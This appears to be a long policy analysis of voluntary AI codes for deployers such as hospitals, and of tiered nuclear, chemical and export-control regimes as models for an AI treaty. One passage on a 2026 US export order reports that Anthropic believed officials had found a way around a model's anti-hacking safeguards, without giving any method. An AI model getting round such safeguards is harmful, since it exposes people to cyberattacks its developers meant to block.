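Suppose a hospital uses the Dutch firm's program to draft discharge letters. Before switching it on, staff would assess the risks. The program might leave out an allergy or give the wrong dose, and a family doctor might act on the letter. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, calls this step "map". The hospital would then measure the risks, for example by running the program on old records, and decide how to manage them. But the framework sets no acceptable error rate, so two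 hospitals could both say they follow it even if one tolerates a wrong dose in 1 of every 200 letters and the other in 1 of every 20,000.

Human oversight would mean a doctor reads each letter and can reject it. This can easily become a formality, because a doctor with forty letters and ten minutes will probably approve them all. A more useful code would have the hospital record how often doctors change a draft, and occasionally plant an error to see whether they catch it.

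The hospital would also tell patients that software had drafted the letter. The EU already requires deployers to label deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. The European Commission has a code that explains how to do this and, like the EU's code for model providers, helps organisations meet a legal duty. A discharge letter to one patient does not concern a matter of public interest, so the hospital would be giving notice voluntarily.

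Once the program is running, somebody has to record its mistakes and report them to the Dutch firm, which may need to pass them to OpenAI. Patients also need someone to complain to and a way to get a letter corrected. Codes are often weak on these points. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which describes existing frameworks as less thorough on consulting affected people and putting harm right. The guidance has six steps: adopting a policy, finding harm, reducing it, tracking it, reporting publicly and providing a remedy.

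Governments that adhere to the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies must also run a national contact point, where anybody can complain about a multinational's conduct. The contact point can mediate and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine the company or order compensation. A patient with a complaint about a local hospital would normally have to go elsewhere.

### Which texts are written for deployers

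Article 95 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage others to write two kinds of voluntary code. Under one kind, organisations apply to ordinary AI systems the requirements that the Act makes compulsory for high-risk systems, such as record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these requirements concern system design, so they suit the Dutch firm better than the hospital.

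The other kind of code can cover any AI system and is open to deployers. Under the EU AI Act, these codes should have clear objectives and "key performance indicators", which are figures that show whether adopters are meeting the objectives. According to the law firm CMS, individual companies or their associations can write these codes. A hospital association could write one for discharge letters and use the share of drafts containing a serious error as an indicator. The Commission must assess how well the codes work within two years of the Act starting to apply, and every three years after that.

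The OECD guidance has a wider audience. Chartered Secretary's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) lists three groups of companies: those that supply inputs for AI, those that develop, deploy or operate it, and those that use it. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, gives banks, hospitals and universities as examples of users. OECD Watch is disappointed that the guidance does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

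Canada's voluntary code of September 2023 separates developers of generative AI from "managers", who put a system into operation, control access to it or monitor it. Under the code, managers should watch for harmful uses, report them to the developer, and make sure that nobody mistakes the system for a human.

| Text | Intended audience | Value to a hospital that trains no models |
| --- | --- | --- |
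| Article 95, codes based on the high-risk requirements | Mainly companies that build AI systems | Limited |
| Article 95, codes for all AI systems | Builders and deployers | High, once somebody writes a suitable code |
| OECD guidance | Suppliers, developers, deployers and users, especially multinationals | Moderate, because it is general |
| NIST framework | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Moderate, because it is general |
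| Canada's code | Developers and managers of generative AI | Moderate |
| G7 code of conduct | Developers of advanced AI | Limited |
| White House and Seoul commitments | The companies that signed | Very little |

The OECD guidance is probably the best starting point for a treaty's lower tier. According to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, all OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU support it, so negotiators would not have to agree on the basic steps again. They would still need more specific codes for hospitals, banks and other sectors, because a step like "track implementation" doesn't specify how many letters a hospital should check.

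### How a code can gain force

A hospital can legally ignore a voluntary code, but other people can make that choice expensive, and buyers can do so most directly. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic computer security, for some contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. A health ministry could likewise buy letter-writing software only from firms that follow an AI code. The Dutch firm could still ignore the code, but it would lose public hospitals as customers.

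Insurers can charge more, or refuse cover, if a hospital doesn't follow a code. To set a sensible price, they need to know whether the code reduces claims. The British government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. Some of that difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to seek certification. Insurers also have far less data on AI than on cybersecurity.

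Certification lets an outsider check what an adopter claims. Auditors can already certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI that is open to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Because auditors certify the management system, a certificate would show that the hospital has a procedure for reviewing mistakes, but not that its letters are accurate.

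Courts can also give a code some weight. If a patient sues after a wrong dose, the hospital's failure to follow a widely accepted code may be evidence of negligence. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, points out that compliance can help the defendant. A firm can use its membership of a programme to argue that it followed accepted practice.

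That defence has limits. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. An industry therefore can't reliably protect itself by writing a weak code and following it. Legislators can strengthen the defence, as in Texas, where a company that finds its own breach of the state's AI law through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

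Companies may also adopt a code because they expect a law if they don't. This incentive lasts only while a law seems likely. Canada's government introduced its code to cover the period before parliament passed an AI bill, but the bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Companies could keep following the code, but they no longer had that law to prepare for.

A treaty could use some of these pressures without moving deployers into the upper tier. For instance, it could require governments buying AI systems to prefer suppliers that follow the code. The duty would fall on governments, so a private clinic could still ignore the code.

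### What AI companies did with their pledges

Most of the evidence on voluntary AI codes is about developers. The most detailed study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 16 companies that made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence of compliance that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

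The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed about a year later than most of the others, did worst with 13%. Companies did well where publicity helps sales. All 16 described what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. The paper's abstract gives the average for that commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the individual scores.

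These figures measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights very well without explaining how. Companies could also earn points for work they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues had no record of how the companies behaved before signing, so the scores can't show what the commitments changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better.

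The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they included a deadline. The companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in 2025, out of twenty that had signed by then. The Midas Project gave the signatories mostly poor grades, which suggests that publishing a framework was easier than meeting the other commitments.

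The G7's Hiroshima code has eleven broad commitments. In 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which organisations answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and the Canadian telephone company TELUS. The OECD publishes their answers, so readers can compare the companies' claims, but it doesn't audit them. A company with little to report can choose not to take part.

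A hospital differs from OpenAI in ways that could make its compliance better or worse. Few journalists would notice if it dropped a code, and it may have no staff assigned to report on AI. But checking letters is cheaper than protecting a frontier model from foreign spies, the hospital benefits directly from catching mistakes, and health regulators already supervise it. The scores therefore don't show how many hospitals would follow a code, but they suggest that adopters will publish little unless the code specifies exactly what to publish.

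The study also supports separate codes for developers and deployers. The White House's request to protect model weights went to companies that mostly don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues think some low scores reflect this poor fit. By contrast, fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them only because they had no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a particular company or part of the supply chain. Otherwise, a hospital could score well on a code by getting credit for requirements that don't apply to it.

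### Three decades of pollution programmes

Environmental regulators have used voluntary programmes for much longer. The framework in *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009), as summarised in *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), judges them by how many organisations take part and how much taking part changes the average participant. Suppose 5% of a country's hospitals adopt an AI code and make 20% fewer errors as a result. If the hospitals are of similar size, total errors nationally fall by only 1%.

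Participation is often a weak point of voluntary programmes. The US Environmental Protection Agency offered public recognition and fewer routine inspections to members of its Performance Track. At its peak in 2008, the programme had about 575 members out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Coglianese and Nash describe a paradox in which governments attach strict entry conditions to programmes with generous rewards, and few firms then want to join. Private programmes can grow larger. In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Nash found that ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, had about ten times as many American members as Performance Track, even though it offered smaller rewards.

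The effect on each participant is hard to measure, as the EPA's 33/50 programme shows. Companies that joined promised to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, and the EPA aimed for cuts of a third by 1992 and half by 1995. One study that Coglianese and Nash review credited the programme with a reduction of about 28% in its first three years. Another found that firms had made most of the cuts before the programme began. In the chemical industry, the apparent benefit disappeared when a researcher left out two ozone-depleting substances that binding rules under the Montreal Protocol already required firms to phase out.

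Outside certification seems to help slightly. In one of the most careful studies of ISO 14001, certified facilities spent on average one week less in breach of regulations than other facilities.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside checks. The main American trade association started it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each firm chose its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. When King and Lenox wrote about the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

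King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using government-mandated emissions reports. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products. Members of the programme tended to be dirtier than their competitors, and they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it made members cleaner.

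The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the pace increased after 1990 because non-members sped up. A trade association that looked only at the industry total could have presented this as a success for its code. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may still have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the firms that had not joined. Their study predates 2002, when the association began to require outside audits.

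### When a code is enough

Supporters of voluntary codes argue that they spread good practice quickly and cheaply. Governments can issue one without waiting for parliament, and organisations can adapt it to their own work. This argument is strongest when the practice also benefits the organisation that adopts it. A hospital that copies another hospital's method for catching wrong doses avoids lawsuits and saves its doctors time, so it has a reason to adopt the method without any threat. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. A bank whose software wrongly rejects loan applicants may never hear from most of them, but it pays for every extra check.

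Codes can also be expensive. According to Coglianese and Nash, the EPA spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006. Their review suggests that these programmes work best when officials check members' claims and regulation is a real possibility. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer studied seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and concluded that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory rules.

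An international voluntary code would also operate in countries with weak regulators, which could make it less effective. Mexican officials chose a voluntary programme for tanneries because they lacked the means to enforce compulsory rules, and the same weakness undermined the programme. Chile had more success with negotiated agreements. Coglianese and Nash report that these agreements had clear targets, deadlines, monitoring and penalties, and that a fairly strong regulator backed them.

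Critics say that codes attract organisations that already comply. The early signatories in Washington and the firms that had cut their emissions before 33/50 began fit this description, but Responsible Care attracted the dirtier firms. A patient therefore learns little from a hospital's membership, because the hospital may have been careful all along or may have joined to hide a poor record. Published error rates and outside checks would help patients tell the difference, though they would also discourage some hospitals from joining.

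Critics also worry that a code makes legislation less likely. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for stricter regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. Other researchers repeated the study for *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), an article on a Harvard Law School forum. They found no effect in the full sample, and an effect of less than two points out of 100 among participants who passed a comprehension check. Their conclusion concerns the general public, so officials and activists, who have more influence over legislation, might still react as they did in the original experiments.

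If near-universal membership in a voluntary code weakens the demand for law, a code for deployers is less likely to delay legislation than a code for frontier developers. Thousands of hospitals and banks will not all join, but there are so few leading developers that nearly all of them could. Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made their White House commitments together in July 2023. This difference in likely membership is a reason to keep voluntary codes out of the upper tier, though the argument relies on experiments about pollution.

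A treaty could reduce the remaining risk by fixing a date, perhaps three years after the code begins, when governments must decide whether to make parts of it compulsory. Governments would need good data by then, but Coglianese and Nash note that they rarely record how organisations perform before a voluntary programme starts, or collect comparable figures from those that stay out. For discharge letters, health ministries would have to start counting serious errors at a sample of hospitals before any of them adopts the code, and keep counting at those that never do.

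## Tiers in nuclear, chemical and export-control regimes

Governments have sorted states, chemicals and weapons technology into tiers since the 1960s. Their agreements show who accepts heavier duties, who resents them, and how well the distinctions between tiers still work when technology changes.

| Regime | What it sorts | Who has the heavier duties | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | States | States without nuclear weapons | Treaty |
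| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Chemicals, by danger and quantity | Plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals | Treaty, applied to companies through national law |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Missiles, drones and their parts | Exporters of the largest systems | Political understanding; national licensing laws bind exporters |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | Arms and goods with military uses | Exporters of the most sensitive goods | Political understanding; national licensing laws bind exporters |
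| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Countries | Buyers outside the United States and 18 allies | American regulation, never enforced |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides states into two classes by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, would have to give up its weapons to join. India, Pakistan and Israel have never been parties to the treaty.

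Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The other parties promise never to acquire them, and Article III obliges them to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards, although all of them now let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites under voluntary agreements. The United States offered to accept inspections in 1967, largely because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a commercial disadvantage.

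The non-nuclear states received two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline and assigns nobody to judge progress. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of agreements and decisions in Washington and Moscow. But all five states still have nuclear weapons, and none has set a date for giving them up.

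Many governments resent the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister later that year, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The inequality has also made verification harder. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any further safeguards until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a uniform agreement that bans the weapons for all its parties, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

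The NPT has still done better than many people expected. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, whereas nine have them now. Historians disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty and how much to American security guarantees for countries such as Japan and West Germany.

A treaty that put binding duties on frontier developers would reverse the NPT's arrangement, in which states without nuclear weapons accept the stricter controls. The United States and China would have to supervise most of the companies concerned, and countries without a frontier developer could hardly complain that the treaty burdened them unfairly. The resistance would come from the American and Chinese governments, whose participation matters most and who can refuse much more easily than most non-nuclear states could in 1968.

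Being a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT is a privilege, so the negotiators limited the class to states that had tested a bomb before a fixed date. If they had included any state with a bomb, India could have gained the privilege by testing one. A disclosure treaty gives frontier developers no privilege, so it can leave the class open and define it by a threshold.

This is less true of a treaty that prohibits new large training runs but lets companies keep their existing models, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Early developers would have an advantage similar to that of the five nuclear-weapon states.

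### States with almost nothing to inspect

Under ordinary safeguards, a state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg for plutonium).

Full accounting made little sense for a country with a few grams of nuclear material in a hospital, so in 1971 the IAEA began to offer a small quantities protocol. It suspended most safeguards for states with no nuclear facility and very little material (for example, no more than 10 tonnes of natural uranium). These states didn't have to send the IAEA an initial inventory, and the agency had no right to carry out routine inspections, so it could do little to check whether a state still qualified.

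The IAEA's board tightened the terms in 2005. A state that is planning a nuclear facility no longer qualifies. States that still qualify must send an inventory and tell the agency as soon as they decide to build a facility, and inspectors can visit them again. But the new terms applied to a state that already had a protocol only once it agreed to them, and some states took many years. Saudi Arabia signed the old version in 2005, shortly before the change, and kept it until the end of 2024, although it was planning nuclear power stations by then.

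An AI treaty would face the same problem with companies that claim to be below the compute threshold. It could require any company with a large number of AI chips to send its regulator a one-page statement each year giving the size of its largest training run. The statement would cost the company very little, and the regulator could compare it with cloud providers' records.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

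The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, is a closer model for AI because it sorts activities rather than states and applies to private factories. Its basic prohibition is uniform. No party may make, keep or use chemical weapons, and any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable type and quantity. The tiers determine which plants must report their work and which of them inspectors can visit.

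The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

| Schedule | Examples | Declaration | Routine inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost all production; no country may hold more than 1 tonne in total | All declared facilities |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can be turned into mustard gas | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year |
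| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |

Armies used phosgene in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foam. If a plant makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year, it is below the 30-tonne threshold and its owner doesn't have to declare it. If it makes 50 tonnes, the owner has to declare the plant to a national authority, which informs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. If it makes 250 tonnes, the OPCW can also inspect the plant, with 120 hours' notice and for no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend the visit.

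The 30-tonne limit applies to each plant, while the 200-tonne limit applies to the declared production of the whole site. Two plants on one site that make 120 tonnes each are therefore open to inspection. On a literal reading, a company with ten separate plants that make 25 tonnes each would declare nothing, though together they would make 250 tonnes. Few companies would build ten small plants to avoid a declaration and a one-day inspection, but an AI developer can divide its computing among subsidiaries much more cheaply.

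Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year, with roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection. It visited plants with Schedule 2 chemicals far more often than those with Schedule 3 chemicals. Companies can protect trade secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment unrelated to the inspection. The American chemical industry's main trade association helped work out these rules during the negotiations and later lobbied the US Senate to ratify the Convention.

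National implementation was slower. The United States ratified in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the Convention contains no such exception. A frontier AI treaty could face similar exceptions and delays. A three-year delay would be serious because a developer can train several generations of models in that time.

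The parties finished destroying their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, in 2023. The Convention did not prevent all use of chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in 2017.

Chlorine isn't on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because industry uses so much of it. Novichok, the nerve agent that poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, wasn't on them either until the parties added it in 2019. That was the first change to the schedules in 22 years.

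Neither gap made the attacks legal, because the uniform prohibition covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon. An AI treaty could likewise combine a uniform prohibition with tiered reporting. It could require every state to prohibit anyone from knowingly helping to build a biological weapon with an AI system, and require only frontier developers to report on their models. A company that made a small but dangerous model would have no reports to file, but it would still break the law if it knowingly helped a customer build a biological weapon.

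### Missiles and fast computers

An export control is a law that requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods or information abroad. Some governments coordinate their lists of controlled items to keep buyers from going to another country instead. These arrangements usually aren't treaties, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

The seven largest Western economies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Category I includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much. Members should normally refuse to export Category I systems, and they may not export factories for making them. Category II covers smaller systems and many components, and members decide on those exports case by case.

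Manufacturers have designed weapons to fall just under these limits. Russia's Iskander-E, the export version of a missile its own army uses, has an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. Members can also reinterpret categories they find inconvenient. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat large drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. One of its reasons was that China, which isn't a member, was already selling armed drones to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

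The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list has a basic tier and two stricter ones, for "sensitive" and "very sensitive" items. Members tell each other more about exports in the stricter tiers. They change the lists by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block additions. Since 2022 several Western members have therefore acted outside the Arrangement to introduce matching controls on items such as quantum computers.

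When technology improves quickly, a numerical limit can soon cover ordinary products, as happened with US controls on computer exports. In the 1990s the United States sorted countries into four tiers for these exports. From early 1998, an American company had to notify the government before it sent a computer capable of more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to the third tier, which included China, India and Russia. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and in 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded an export limit.

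The government raised the limit to 6,500, then 12,500, 28,000, 85,000 and finally, in 2002, 190,000 million operations per second, a 95-fold increase in four years. The General Accounting Office, which audits the executive for Congress, objected that year that the administration hadn't properly analysed the faster computers' potential military uses. Wassenaar's members later adopted a different unit and raised their limit from 0.75 to 70 of the new units between 2006 and the early 2020s.

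Officials raised these limits because the machines had become too common to control, even though they were just as useful for designing weapons as before. A regulator could face the same pressure to raise an AI compute threshold once more companies pass it than its staff can monitor.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States used country tiers again in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework extended licensing requirements for advanced AI chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks or mass surveillance, but could also bring large benefits if used by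 organisations it had checked.

The rule had three tiers:

- Eighteen allies would keep essentially unrestricted access to American chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among them.
- About 120 countries would have limits on their purchases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.
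- For countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence.

In the middle tier, BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation and refuse them after that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. LexBlog gives the allocation as 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of chip speed, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a country could buy roughly 50,000 of them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* gives the same figure. A government that made security commitments could get up to twice as many.

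The US AI Diffusion Framework gave countries an incentive to move up a tier, but the United States alone wrote the rules and decided which tier each country belonged in. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out how much it would have harmed Malaysia, which was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also based their AI plans on buying more chips. The United States had friendly relations with all six countries.

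On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

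The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were unsure during this time which parts of it were still valid. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026.

Country tiers survived in a less visible form. The regulation that removed the Diffusion Rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on to China. It exempts customers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia can therefore avoid the licence requirement if the exporter meets reporting rules, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same chips.

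### An export order for one company

The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights never took effect in practice, but in June 2026 the United States used export law to restrict two models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

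The two models were the same underlying system, with more safeguards in Fable 5. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June, Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had lifted the restrictions on both models.

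In effect, the government had created an upper tier for a single company, without a published threshold that other developers could use to judge whether they were next. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes Anthropic's objection that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company didn't dispute that governments should be able to stop an unsafe release. In a statement in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, it asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

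The order took a model off the market within hours, which none of the American disclosure laws can do. But it divided people by nationality, which has little to do with whether they would misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to separate the users, a Canadian hospital would have lost access while an American criminal kept it.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that export law is designed for the transfer of a particular item from one party to another, such as a shipment of chips or a file of technical data. It doesn't fit well with a model that continuously answers questions over the internet, because the "export" could be the weights, each answer or the capability. Hoefer also warns that a series of individual orders can gradually become a set of rules that nobody has debated.

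The November regulation abolished the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The United States therefore has detailed export rules for AI chips but apparently relies on individual orders, like the one to Anthropic, for models.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025, the United States also launched Pax Silica, a group of countries organized around the AI supply chain, with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. By the second half of 2026 the group had 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean cites critics who call the group non-binding and unfocused and find it odd that Canada and Mexico aren't members.

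On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) relayed a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign the following week.

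Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text of the declaration. The signatories all want to protect sensitive technologies, from chips to technical knowledge, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy supplies and data networks. They plan working groups on five proposed subjects, including supply-chain cooperation and the security of AI systems. The declaration sets no thresholds or deadlines and doesn't require developers to disclose anything. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

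The declaration treats all its signatories alike, but three of the nine partners came under new American export restrictions in the same week. On the day they signed, BIS announced a regulation that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. According to Holland & Knight, the same regulation requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions between preapproved companies, and denies Israeli chip designers a status open to their competitors in many allied countries.

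Pax Silica's members mainly want to keep technology away from hostile outsiders, whereas parties to a disclosure treaty would have to tell outsiders about dangers. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrases China's foreign ministry as criticising "closed, exclusive groupings" in response to the declaration. A group like this could be useful for agreeing on chip tracking, but it would be an awkward fit for a treaty that depends on Chinese developers reporting incidents.

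### Where the analogies fail

Belfield makes the best case for the nuclear comparison and models two of his proposed institutions on the IAEA and the NPT. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can count. The supply chain for AI chips is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

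Counting chips does not track copies of a model. A plant that loses 8 kg of plutonium to theft has 8 kg less, which a careful inspector can notice, but a developer whose model weights are copied still has the original, and its records look the same. Even nuclear accounts are imperfect. In 2003 Japan reported that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a reprocessing plant at Tokai, though it later reduced the figure to 59 kg. Supporters of chip controls can fairly reply that a thief still needs hardware to run a large model for many users. That requirement helps less against a thief who needs only a few dozen chips to plan one attack.

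Customers can also use chips remotely, which they cannot do with enriched uranium. A Chinese company, for example, can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia. BIS (2026) gave this remote access as the reason for its November regulation. The regulation requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

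National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the requirement can apply even to chips already installed abroad if the data centre changes customers. A treaty based on counting chips would therefore also need reliable records of who uses them.

Another difference is that governments own nuclear weapons, while companies own frontier models and compete on how they make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can still reach private companies. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent, because it bound only the most capable powers, the United States and the Soviet Union. They eliminated a class of missiles, and for 13 years Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived next to a privately owned rocket-motor factory in Utah to check what left the plant.

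Inspectors can often do this kind of work without learning the company's secrets. In 2004, for example, Brazil kept its uranium centrifuges behind panels, and the IAEA agreed to check the pipes and valves around them. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model can help with a cyberattack, however, has to use the model itself, and some tests require access to its inner workings. Developers could protect the weights by letting evaluators work on the company's own computers, but a foreign evaluator might still learn a great deal about what the model can do and how the company trained it.

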